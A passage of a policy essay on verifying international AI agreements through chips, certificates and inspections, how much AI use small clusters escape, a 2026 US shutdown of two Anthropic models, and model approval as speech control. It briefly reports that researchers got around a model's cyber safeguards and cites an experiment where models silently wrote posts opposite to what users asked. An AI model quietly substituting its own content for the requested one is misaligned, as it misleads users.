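Certificates help an authority discover an unapproved model after it has run, whereas a locked chip would prevent it from running. The chip could compare each model's fingerprint with an approved list before starting work. Alternatively, it could slow down or stop unless the authority regularly examined its certificates and renewed its licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate security processor that would sit next to each AI chip and control what the chip may do.

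Locked chips could protect users' privacy better than most of the other methods, because the device can check the model against the approved list without sending the authority any data. They would also give the authority the most control, and an error in the list could stop a service everywhere at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the security processor alone, it could hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips.

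One proposal is to include two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever their outputs differ. This would make a secret flaw much harder to exploit, but a fault in either processor could stop the chip. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the operator's side issues its own licences, and the authority can see what has been licensed but cannot refuse it.

A licence could also set conditions on countries or customers, which would let the authority approve services as well as models. But the chip cannot independently confirm who a customer is, so the authority would have to rely on the operator or demand customer records.

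Estimates of how soon locked chips could be ready vary widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the security processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about hardware verification between rival states. The most optimistic expected production at scale to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible.

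### Reading prompts and answers

None of these methods shows whether someone is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. To find out, a person or a program has to examine the prompts and answers. Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of examiner: software that runs fixed tests, AI systems that investigate further when they find something suspicious, and people.

The examination could take place on a trusted machine that reports only whether the service complied, an answer that reveals almost nothing about a user. If a result was ambiguous, inspectors could ask for more detail, but each addition would weaken users' privacy. Ten kilobytes of output could contain more than 1,500 words of conversation.

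People are the hardest to include because operators can't wipe an inspector's memory as they can a computer's. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could work in a closed facility and send out one bit per judgement. Afterwards, the assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. Harack and colleagues also consider having assessors live in isolation for years to protect the most sensitive secrets, but regard this as unworkable in most cases.

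A small sample is also much less useful for finding dangerous conversations than for finding an unapproved model. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, an examiner would have to read about three million chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. Catching most of them would mean examining nearly every conversation, which only software could do. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, then out of a billion conversations it would flag about a million harmless ones and at most a thousand dangerous ones. If people reviewed the flagged conversations, nearly all the ones they read would be harmless.

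An authority could avoid much of this by approving the operator's safety filter together with its model. The authority would test the filter with its own questions, and certificates would show that the same filter had processed every conversation. Inspectors would not read users' messages, but they would not know what the filter had missed. Fixed tests and certificates could support such a rule in principle, though the weaknesses in chip security would affect it too.

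### Rules about use require more information

An authority that only wants to prevent large training runs does not need to identify any model or read any prompt. It can also accept fairly large errors, because a forbidden run on the chatbot company's 2,000 chips would take almost a fifth of a month.

A ban on unapproved models leaves much less room for error. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the same 2,000 chips, those 20 could run a trillion-weight model all month. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and they accept that smaller deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of power sensors. They think only certificates from the chips, or devices that read the traffic between chips, might be precise enough.

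An authority could know exactly which models were running and still miss dangerous use. A permitted model helping with forbidden AI research would pass inspection, because its fingerprint would be correct and its answers would match when inspectors ran it again. An authority that moved from limiting training to preventing dangerous inference might therefore have to examine prompts and answers as well as identify models.

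### When the methods might be ready

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that inspectors could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also expected that operators could evade technical verification methods until there was substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner and would reveal little about users. But they depend on many people knowing about a violation, and a handful of people can run a trained model on a few chips.

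In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten were more confident about facilities already under supervision. They expected cameras, external measurements, security features on the chips and repeated jobs to prevent violations there, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. But they left open whether external devices could verify every older chip that lacks built-in security.

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could rely more on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that is not yet ready. To check a limit on training, inspectors might need to do little more than count chips and check cables. But to check rules about models or their use without reliable certificates or a trusted machine, they might have to examine weights, code and conversations directly. Users would then have less privacy than under an agreement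 that waited for the technology.

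## How much of the world's AI use would need approval?

All of these checks would take place on declared chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents go undeclared, so the authority could not check any service that fits on one. The draft does not require approval for inference on larger clusters either, but an authority that began approving models or services would probably do so through the chips it already monitored.

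### What 16 chips could serve

Mistral Large 4 is a useful test because it only just fits on 16 H100s. The French company Mistral AI released the weights in October 2026. Its *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through four of these and one shared expert, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. The chips must hold all the experts in memory, because the next token might need any of them. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.05 of the 1.28 terabytes of memory on the 16 chips.

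Each active weight requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 104 billion operations. If the chips achieve 30% of their top speed at 16-bit precision, the cluster's limit is:

16 × 989 trillion × 0.3 ÷ 104 billion ≈ 46,000 tokens a second

That is almost 4 billion tokens a day, enough for about 390,000 people using 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words) each. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that the October preview had 49 billion active weights, which would give about 48,000 tokens a second. Running the model with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double either figure.

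A real service would fall far short of this limit because conversations also take up memory. The chips store intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. ApX's *Mistral Large 3* estimates that the previous model needs 352 kilobytes per token, or 2.75 gigabytes for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. If Large 4 needs a similar amount, the remaining 230 gigabytes would hold about 80 such conversations, so only about 80 people could receive answers at once. A single conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, would not fit.

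Memory speed also limits how fast the chips can answer those 80 people. With that many conversations in progress, each step uses nearly all the model's experts, so the chips must read almost their entire memory to add one token to each answer. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes, which allows at most 42 steps a second. At that rate, the cluster would write about 3,400 tokens a second, enough for 29,000 people.

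| Assumptions | Tokens a second | People at 10,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4, limited only by arithmetic | 46,000 | 390,000 |
| Large 4 at 8 bits, with memory for conversations | 3,400 | 29,000 |
| The same, with weights stored at 4 bits | 11,500 | 99,000 |
| Large 4 at 8 bits, where users supply four-fifths of the tokens | 13,000 | 110,000 |
| Mistral Small 4, limited only by arithmetic | 396,000 | 3.4 million |

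Storing the weights at 4 bits helps because it leaves more room for conversations, although it can make the answers slightly worse. The fourth row is higher than the second because chips can read many tokens of a user's document at once but must write an answer one token at a time. The last row uses a much smaller model, with 119 billion weights, 6 billion of them active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*. All five rows assume even demand throughout the day. If demand doubled at the busiest hour, the cluster could serve only half as many people.

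These numbers are very small compared with the largest services. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Serving that many people at 10,000 tokens a day would take about 3,000 of these clusters if arithmetic were the only limit, or 41,000 counting the memory needed for conversations. Many weekly users need far less than 10,000 tokens a day, but even a tenth of that demand would require hundreds of clusters.

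One cluster might be enough for a town or a university, though. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost about $17 for each of 29,000 users. Newer chips make this easier. Journal du Net reports that Mistral planned compressed versions of Large 4 that run on four to eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Eight B200s exceed the draft's memory limit for an undeclared cluster, but four are well within it and can hold the 4-bit version.

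### When many small clusters count as one

A company could try to serve the whole world from thousands of small clusters in different cities. The draft partly addresses this by treating chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The limit on connections would not catch a chatbot, because at 46,000 tokens a second the text leaving a cluster amounts to about 1.5 megabits a second, less than one ten-thousandth of the limit. The authority would have to rely on the last test. A global service would probably meet it, because customers would log in to one system, which would send each question to whichever cluster was free. The company might argue that the clusters do not work together, because they never work on the same question. The test was evidently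 written for hidden training, where the chips must cooperate on one model, and a final agreement would need clearer wording for inference.

Thousands of towns that each downloaded the same model and ran it independently would not form a network. A franchise in which local owners ran the chips and a central company supplied the software, the brand and the billing would be harder to classify. The draft forbids owners from splitting up existing clusters to avoid declaring them. This would stop a large provider from turning itself into a franchise after the agreement took effect, but a new franchise could still grow slowly out of small clusters.

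Private licences would limit some of these services. A hospital may run Mistral Large 4 for its own staff, but anyone who offers it to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, according to news.at. Other open-weight models have no such condition. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, according to a 2026 article in the National Law Review.

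### Open models and personal devices

A small cluster is only useful to someone who has a model to run on it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models, so most undeclared clusters would run open-weight models, which are some months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The National Law Review reports both estimates and suggests that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, may be closer still, but it bases this on a coding leaderboard, not a broad evaluation.

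The importance of this lag depends on whether the agreement also limits training. If developers could keep training new models, an authority that refused to approve a dangerous one might gain only six to eight months before an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared. Under the draft's limits on training, nobody could legally produce that later model, but undeclared clusters could still run models that were already public when the agreement took effect.

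Safeguards would also be weaker on these clusters. Journal du Net reports that Mistral monitors access to Large 4 on its own API and automatically blocks malicious requests. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that monitoring, and the licence allows further training, which could make the model refuse less often. Mistral's tests found that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but the company concedes that it could make real attacks easier. Pierre Stock of Mistral presents the lack of central control as an advantage, because access to a model is much harder to cut off once copies of its weights are all over the internet.

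Open-weight models already account for a large share of use on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers choose among models from many companies through one API. In a 2026 snapshot of its data, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as coming from open or closed models. The National Law Review's figure of 61% for mid-2026 is the share of Chinese models, which leaves out open-weight models from other countries.

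Neither figure measures how much AI use would escape approval. OpenRouter passes requests to hosting companies, and *State of AI* by Aubakirova and Midha (2025) counts more than 60 of them. A host with more than 16 H100s in one place would have to declare them, whatever model it served. The authority could therefore reach an open-weight model in a large data centre as easily as ChatGPT.

OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. Aubakirova and Midha count over five million developers, who have chosen a service designed for comparing and switching models. Their study covers more than 100 trillion tokens. If 1.2 billion people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would use that many in a little over eight days. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model on their own computers.

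Use on personal devices would be the hardest to measure or approve. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced open-weight models with 3, 8 and 14 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the largest model's weights take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. It can summarise a letter or help with a simple program without connecting to a data centre. Such models are much weaker than Large 4, but to approve their use, an authority would have to monitor people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable even if it worked.

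### Countries outside the agreement

The United States and China control about nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to the National Law Review. An agreement between them could therefore cover most of the world's large AI data centres before any other country joined. If either refused to join, a large part of the world's AI services would stay outside it.

The remaining tenth could still serve many people. A non-member country with a data centre of 100,000 H100s could serve 180 million people with Large 4, even at the lower rate of 29,000 people for every 16 chips. Large facilities usually serve more people per chip, because they can spread one copy of a model over more chips, which leaves more memory for conversations. The users could live anywhere, including in member countries, unless their governments blocked the service.

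This capacity would probably shrink over time, because the drafters expect AI chips to last only a few years and members could rarely sell replacements to countries outside the agreement. An outside country could join to get new chips, but the authority would then monitor its data centres.

These figures suggest that an authority backed by both the United States and China could reach most AI use by volume. Nobody can give a precise percentage, because there are no comparable figures for tokens on private clusters and personal devices. The chips outside the authority's reach would still be enough to run capable models for many thousands of small groups, and some kinds of misuse require only a small group.

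### Would the threshold have to fall?

Coverage would also change as models came to need less hardware. Compression alone can move a model out of the authority's reach. ApX estimates that Mistral's previous large model, Large 3, needs about 1.34 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, slightly more than an undeclared cluster may have. At 4 bits it runs on a single server of H100s, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open source AI model* reports that Mistral trained it on about 3,000 chips, so an authority that could easily have reached the training run would miss much of the model's use.

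But growing demand would reduce the number of people each cluster could serve. Someone who lets an AI agent write software all day might use 10 million tokens instead of 10,000. Even at the arithmetic limit, one cluster could serve fewer than 400 such people. Developers also tend to use efficiency gains to build larger models; Large 4, for example, has over 50% more weights than Large 3. The most demanding work might therefore stay in declared facilities even as simpler tasks moved out.

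The pressure to lower the threshold comes mainly from training. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for training to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Even with the draft's restrictions on research, Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to fall, perhaps to eight H100s, although they think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

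Halving the threshold to eight H100s would do little to bring the use of existing models under approval. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Large 4 compressed to 4 bits with about 115 gigabytes to spare. On the same assumptions as before, they could serve about 15,000 people. To prevent the model from running without approval, the authority would have to lower the threshold to six H100s, and further compression could make the model fit on those too.

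An authority concerned only with mass services could raise the threshold instead. Serving Large 4 to ten million people would take at least 400 H100s, so a limit of several hundred chips would cover every large provider while exempting universities and hospitals. But 400 H100s could also finish a forbidden training run in about a month. To enforce the limit on training, the authority therefore has to monitor clusters far too small to matter as global AI services.

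## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models in June 2026?

A government can control an AI service without monitoring any chips, as long as one company runs the service and has to obey that government. In June 2026 the United States Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and within hours two AI models stopped working worldwide. The case is the closest real example of a government deciding, on safety grounds, who may use an AI model, although no international authority took part and nobody inspected a data centre.

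### From voluntary review to a global shutdown

On 2 June the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes commentary by law firms, officials could take up to 30 days to review a model, mainly for its cyber capabilities. Taking part was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licences. The government had not yet published its procedures or defined which models they would cover.

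A week later, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records that Anthropic had limited an earlier version to about 50 partners in April, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

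The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and according to a PYMNTS headline, the department threatened it with criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

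The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI. Sacks considered the weakness grave, and said the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

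Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It warned that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes tests in which several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched what Fable had done in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the order did little to keep that ability from Chinese intelligence. It could still have prevented a more serious attack on the safeguards, although nobody had found one. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome.

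Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. In an essay published days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also asked for outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

Favouritism was a reasonable worry because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In February the Pentagon had announced that it was designating the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that the order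 was retaliation, but the department's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

### How access returned

The shutdown affected people with no plausible connection to Chinese or Russian intelligence. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Canadian developers who could no longer do their work. On 23 June it sued the government in a federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled. Legion argued that a company could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

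At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France met President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he warned them over lunch that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would harm both the economies that relied on American AI and the American companies that sold it.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios, which saw the letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable stayed in place, so Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but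 not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, with a new filter that Anthropic had developed while working closely with the government. The company reports that in more than 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also interferes more often with harmless programming work. Legion then dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

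The government also lifted its export controls on Mythos, although most people still could not use the model. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick withdrew the controls and dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic's announcement agrees. The National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, which might suggest that some export controls survived, but limited access does not show that they did.

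Anthropic restricted access to Mythos before the government did, and continued to afterwards. It restored access for the American organisations approved on 26 June, and said it was coordinating with the government to add more partners at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos after it dropped the licence requirement. In September, Anthropic still limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

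The order also led to government influence over Anthropic's later releases. Lutnick said in a statement quoted by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", and to report malicious activity.

### A private letter to one company

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation, and the department does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. In April 2025 a letter required Nvidia to get a licence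 before selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its financial filing was the only public record of the letter.

The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, or why the restriction had to cover everyone else.

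Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether his department had followed the law's interagency and public notice process, whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

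### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer goes to Canada. Lawyers disagree about whether the company has exported anything. The same issue arises when a foreigner uses Fable inside the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to that person as a "deemed export" to their home country.

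Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt does not release the model. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code. In 2016 it said that merely having potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable users do not see the model's weights or source code.

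The government could answer that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. They can ask it an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. But Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from object code, so it would be odd to treat distillation differently.

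A bill in Congress also suggests that the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department needed new authority. The bill is not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

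Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible, and suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Export law covers information necessary to develop certain products, including equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information reaches the user, so no one would dispute that the company had released it. But this argument justifies blocking only the dangerous answers. To ban the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them, which the two sides disagreed about. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular answers.

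A court's answer to this question would affect the kind of control the government could exercise. If only weights are exports, the government can restrict who holds a copy of a model but not who sends it questions. If dangerous answers are exports, it has a basis for content approval. If remote use is an export, it can decide which foreigners may use any model it chooses to control, which amounts to service approval. The question remains open because Anthropic did not challenge the order in court and Legion's case is over.

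### The older rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Officials would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also applied to models trained abroad in facilities built around American chips, even if no American company was involved in the training.

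The National Law Review found that the rule was still in the federal regulations in July 2026, although several accounts of the Fable case treat it as gone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but according to the article, it had only published a press release and told officials not to enforce the rule. The Commerce Department could have resumed enforcement without consultation or notice. It planned to issue a new rule by 30 September 2026 that would formally rescind and replace the old one. The article appeared before that deadline, so it shows only that the rule had not been formally replaced by July.

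The weight controls would have had little effect on ordinary users of Fable, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein observes that such controls would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the model directly, perhaps including researchers needed to repair its safeguards. They could also affect pooled compute, because an American company might need an export licence to copy its model to any shared data centres abroad. By refusing a licence, the United States could then keep the model out of those data centres even if the international authority had approved it.

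### A release the government shaped without an order

The government might not need an order to restrict access to a model. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the company did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

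OpenAI was in principle free to refuse, since the executive order of 2 June created no duty to obtain permission. But it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's newest models with about 90 minutes' notice. A company in that position might agree to a request it would otherwise reject. Mondaq reasonably questions how voluntary a review can be when the government has recently shown what it can do to a company that disappoints it.

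### Three kinds of control in under three weeks

The events of June touched three of the four levels of approval, but not the one that pooled compute is mainly meant to support.

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| Workload approval | Nothing. No one restricted what Anthropic's chips could do. |
| Model approval | The order named two models, and Lutnick later wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". |
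| Service approval | Foreign nationals lost access, and Mythos returned first to organisations on a government list. |
| Content approval | Fable returned with a filter that blocks more of what users ask. |

The case therefore does little to support the argument that monitoring chips leads to control over AI services, because the United States gained that control through its authority over a company. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the same letter would have done much less to restrict foreign access.

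But the case shows how easily a limited safety concern can grow into broader control. The original problem was a weakness in Fable's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos, whose users Anthropic had already vetted, and it excluded people by nationality, regardless of how they used the models. The administration did seem to want a quick solution. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks's hope that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release". Even so, the government ended the month with more influence over Anthropic's future releases than it had at the start.

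### Would an international authority make this harder or easier?

Even with an international authority in place, the United States could repeat its June order unless the agreement also limited what governments could tell their own companies to do. Without such a limit, a company might need the authority's approval to run a model and still have to obey its own government's order to turn it off.

The authority's own power would depend on its mandate. If it could review only workloads, it would have no lawful way to remove Fable, because the model's servers were doing inference both before and after the Amazon report. If it kept a list of approved models and every declared chip checked that list, it could stop Fable everywhere by deleting one entry, without the company's cooperation.

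Such a decision could be difficult under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues because it would need China's vote, and China would be very unlikely to support a measure meant to keep a model from its own intelligence services. The United States would probably act alone, as it did in June. The two countries could more easily agree to cut off people in countries outside the agreement.

Forethought's proposal for a jointly owned AI project could make a shutdown easier, because the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. If any of them could use a switch alone, an operator would risk a shutdown by any of nine governments instead of just one.

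The authority would also face Anthropic's problem of telling users apart. Chips cannot do this, so the authority would have to make companies collect identity records. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality.

Better records could make a shutdown less damaging, because fewer people would lose access unnecessarily, but they could also make the government more tempted to order one. In June, American customers lost the models too, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, the government would have faced less domestic pressure to restore access.

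An international authority might also be harder to challenge. Legion could ask an American judge to cancel the June order, but international organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a company in its position might have nowhere to sue unless the agreement created a tribunal that could hear its case quickly. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The thirty-day emergency powers in the draft agreement do not currently cover models that are already running, but if the members extended them, a shutdown of that length could begin and end without a Council vote.

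## Would approving models amount to controlling speech and information?

An authority that refuses to approve a model may stop its developer from speaking and keep information from the people who would have used the model. Because developers will train their models to pass the authority's tests, those tests may also change what every approved model says. How serious each objection is depends on what the authority approves.

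| Level | The developer's speech | Users' access to information | What approved models say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload approval | The developer can offer any finished model. | Users lose nothing unless the authority turns off chips. | No effect |
| Model approval | The developer cannot offer a model it has made. | Users lose that model's answers. | Developers train models to pass the tests. |
| Service approval | The company cannot reach some audiences. | Some people lose access because of who they are or where they live. | Companies adapt products to each set of conditions. |
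| Content approval | The reviewer decides what the product may say. | No approved service gives certain answers. | The reviewer shapes answers directly. |

The developer's own free-speech claim is fairly weak. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat a licensing system for AI models. (Scher also led the draft agreement.) Mark and Scher think free-speech law probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which instruct a machine and no person can read. A developer whose model was not approved could still publish its research and opinions.

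Users have a stronger claim, though how strong depends on what else they can use. If one country refuses to approve a model, its residents may find another that provides much the same information. But an authority backed by the United States and China could remove a model from most of the world's large data centres at once.

The effect on approved models could matter most, because it reaches people who never hear that a model was refused, and they may not notice it in the answers. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, reports an experiment in which researchers asked models to write social media posts opposing a particular view. Some models instead wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time, without refusing or explaining. Companies already influence their models' answers in this way, but each does so differently, while a single approval test would push them all in the same direction.

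### China's approval of public AI services

China has the most developed approval system for AI services. Article 4 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to incite subversion of state power. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, but not a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for internal use. This is almost the reverse of the draft agreement, which controls training but not services.

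In China, a company with a new chatbot usually has to file twice (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). It files its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the service itself with the regulator's provincial office. The second filing includes a security assessment. The law calls this filing, not licensing, but in practice a company waits for its filing number before it launches.

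A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment and lists 31 risks, beginning with threats to the political system and national unity. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. The company must also list questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these.

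A model could pass that last test by refusing to discuss politics at all, so the standard includes a third list, of questions the model should answer. These cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The company therefore has to teach its model which answers about the political system are acceptable. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

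Mark and Scher note that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, responded to users' questions about the Tiananmen Square protests with a request to talk about something else. If a company trains such refusals into a model's weights and then publishes the weights, people in other countries can receive a model shaped by a test that their own governments never adopted.

The number of services has grown to several hundred even though each needs approval. Cui (2025), writing in China Daily, gives totals of 64 by December 2023, 302 a year later and more than 490 by July 2025. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, counts 796 by the end of February 2026, along with 481 applications that needed only a lighter registration because they use an already approved model through its API. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the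 regulator announced another 72 services and 49 applications in May. If the regulator had removed none, the totals were then 868 services and 530 applications. These lists don't show how many companies failed or never applied. And since all 868 services had to meet the same political requirements, the number of services is little evidence of the range of views they offer.

Newer rules regulate more of how the products work. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes late-2025 plans for rules on services that imitate human companions, and those rules took effect in July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reports that two of the country's largest providers decided to withdraw features before the deadline. They changed their products without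 the regulator having to refuse anything.

Identity checks also affect what users themselves say. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that providers of "deep synthesis" services, the official term for tools that generate or alter media, must verify each user's identity, for instance by phone or identity card number. People who know a company can link their questions to their names may avoid asking sensitive ones, even if nobody reads them.

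China controls these services without pooled compute, through its authority over companies, as the United States did in June 2026. An international authority's control could extend further, because a model that failed the authority's tests would lose access to declared chips in every member country.

### India's permission rule and Italy's data-protection orders

India tried to introduce approval much more abruptly. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or unreliable AI model. A week earlier, Google's Gemini had given an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law. After the advisory drew heavy criticism, the minister said on social media that it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups.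 On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning users that answers might be unreliable.

The advisory never became a working approval system, so it cannot show how such a system would have treated political speech. But all language models make mistakes, so a power to refuse unreliable ones would have let officials object to almost any model. The advisory's timing gave companies good reason to think that an objection might depend on what a model had said about the prime minister.

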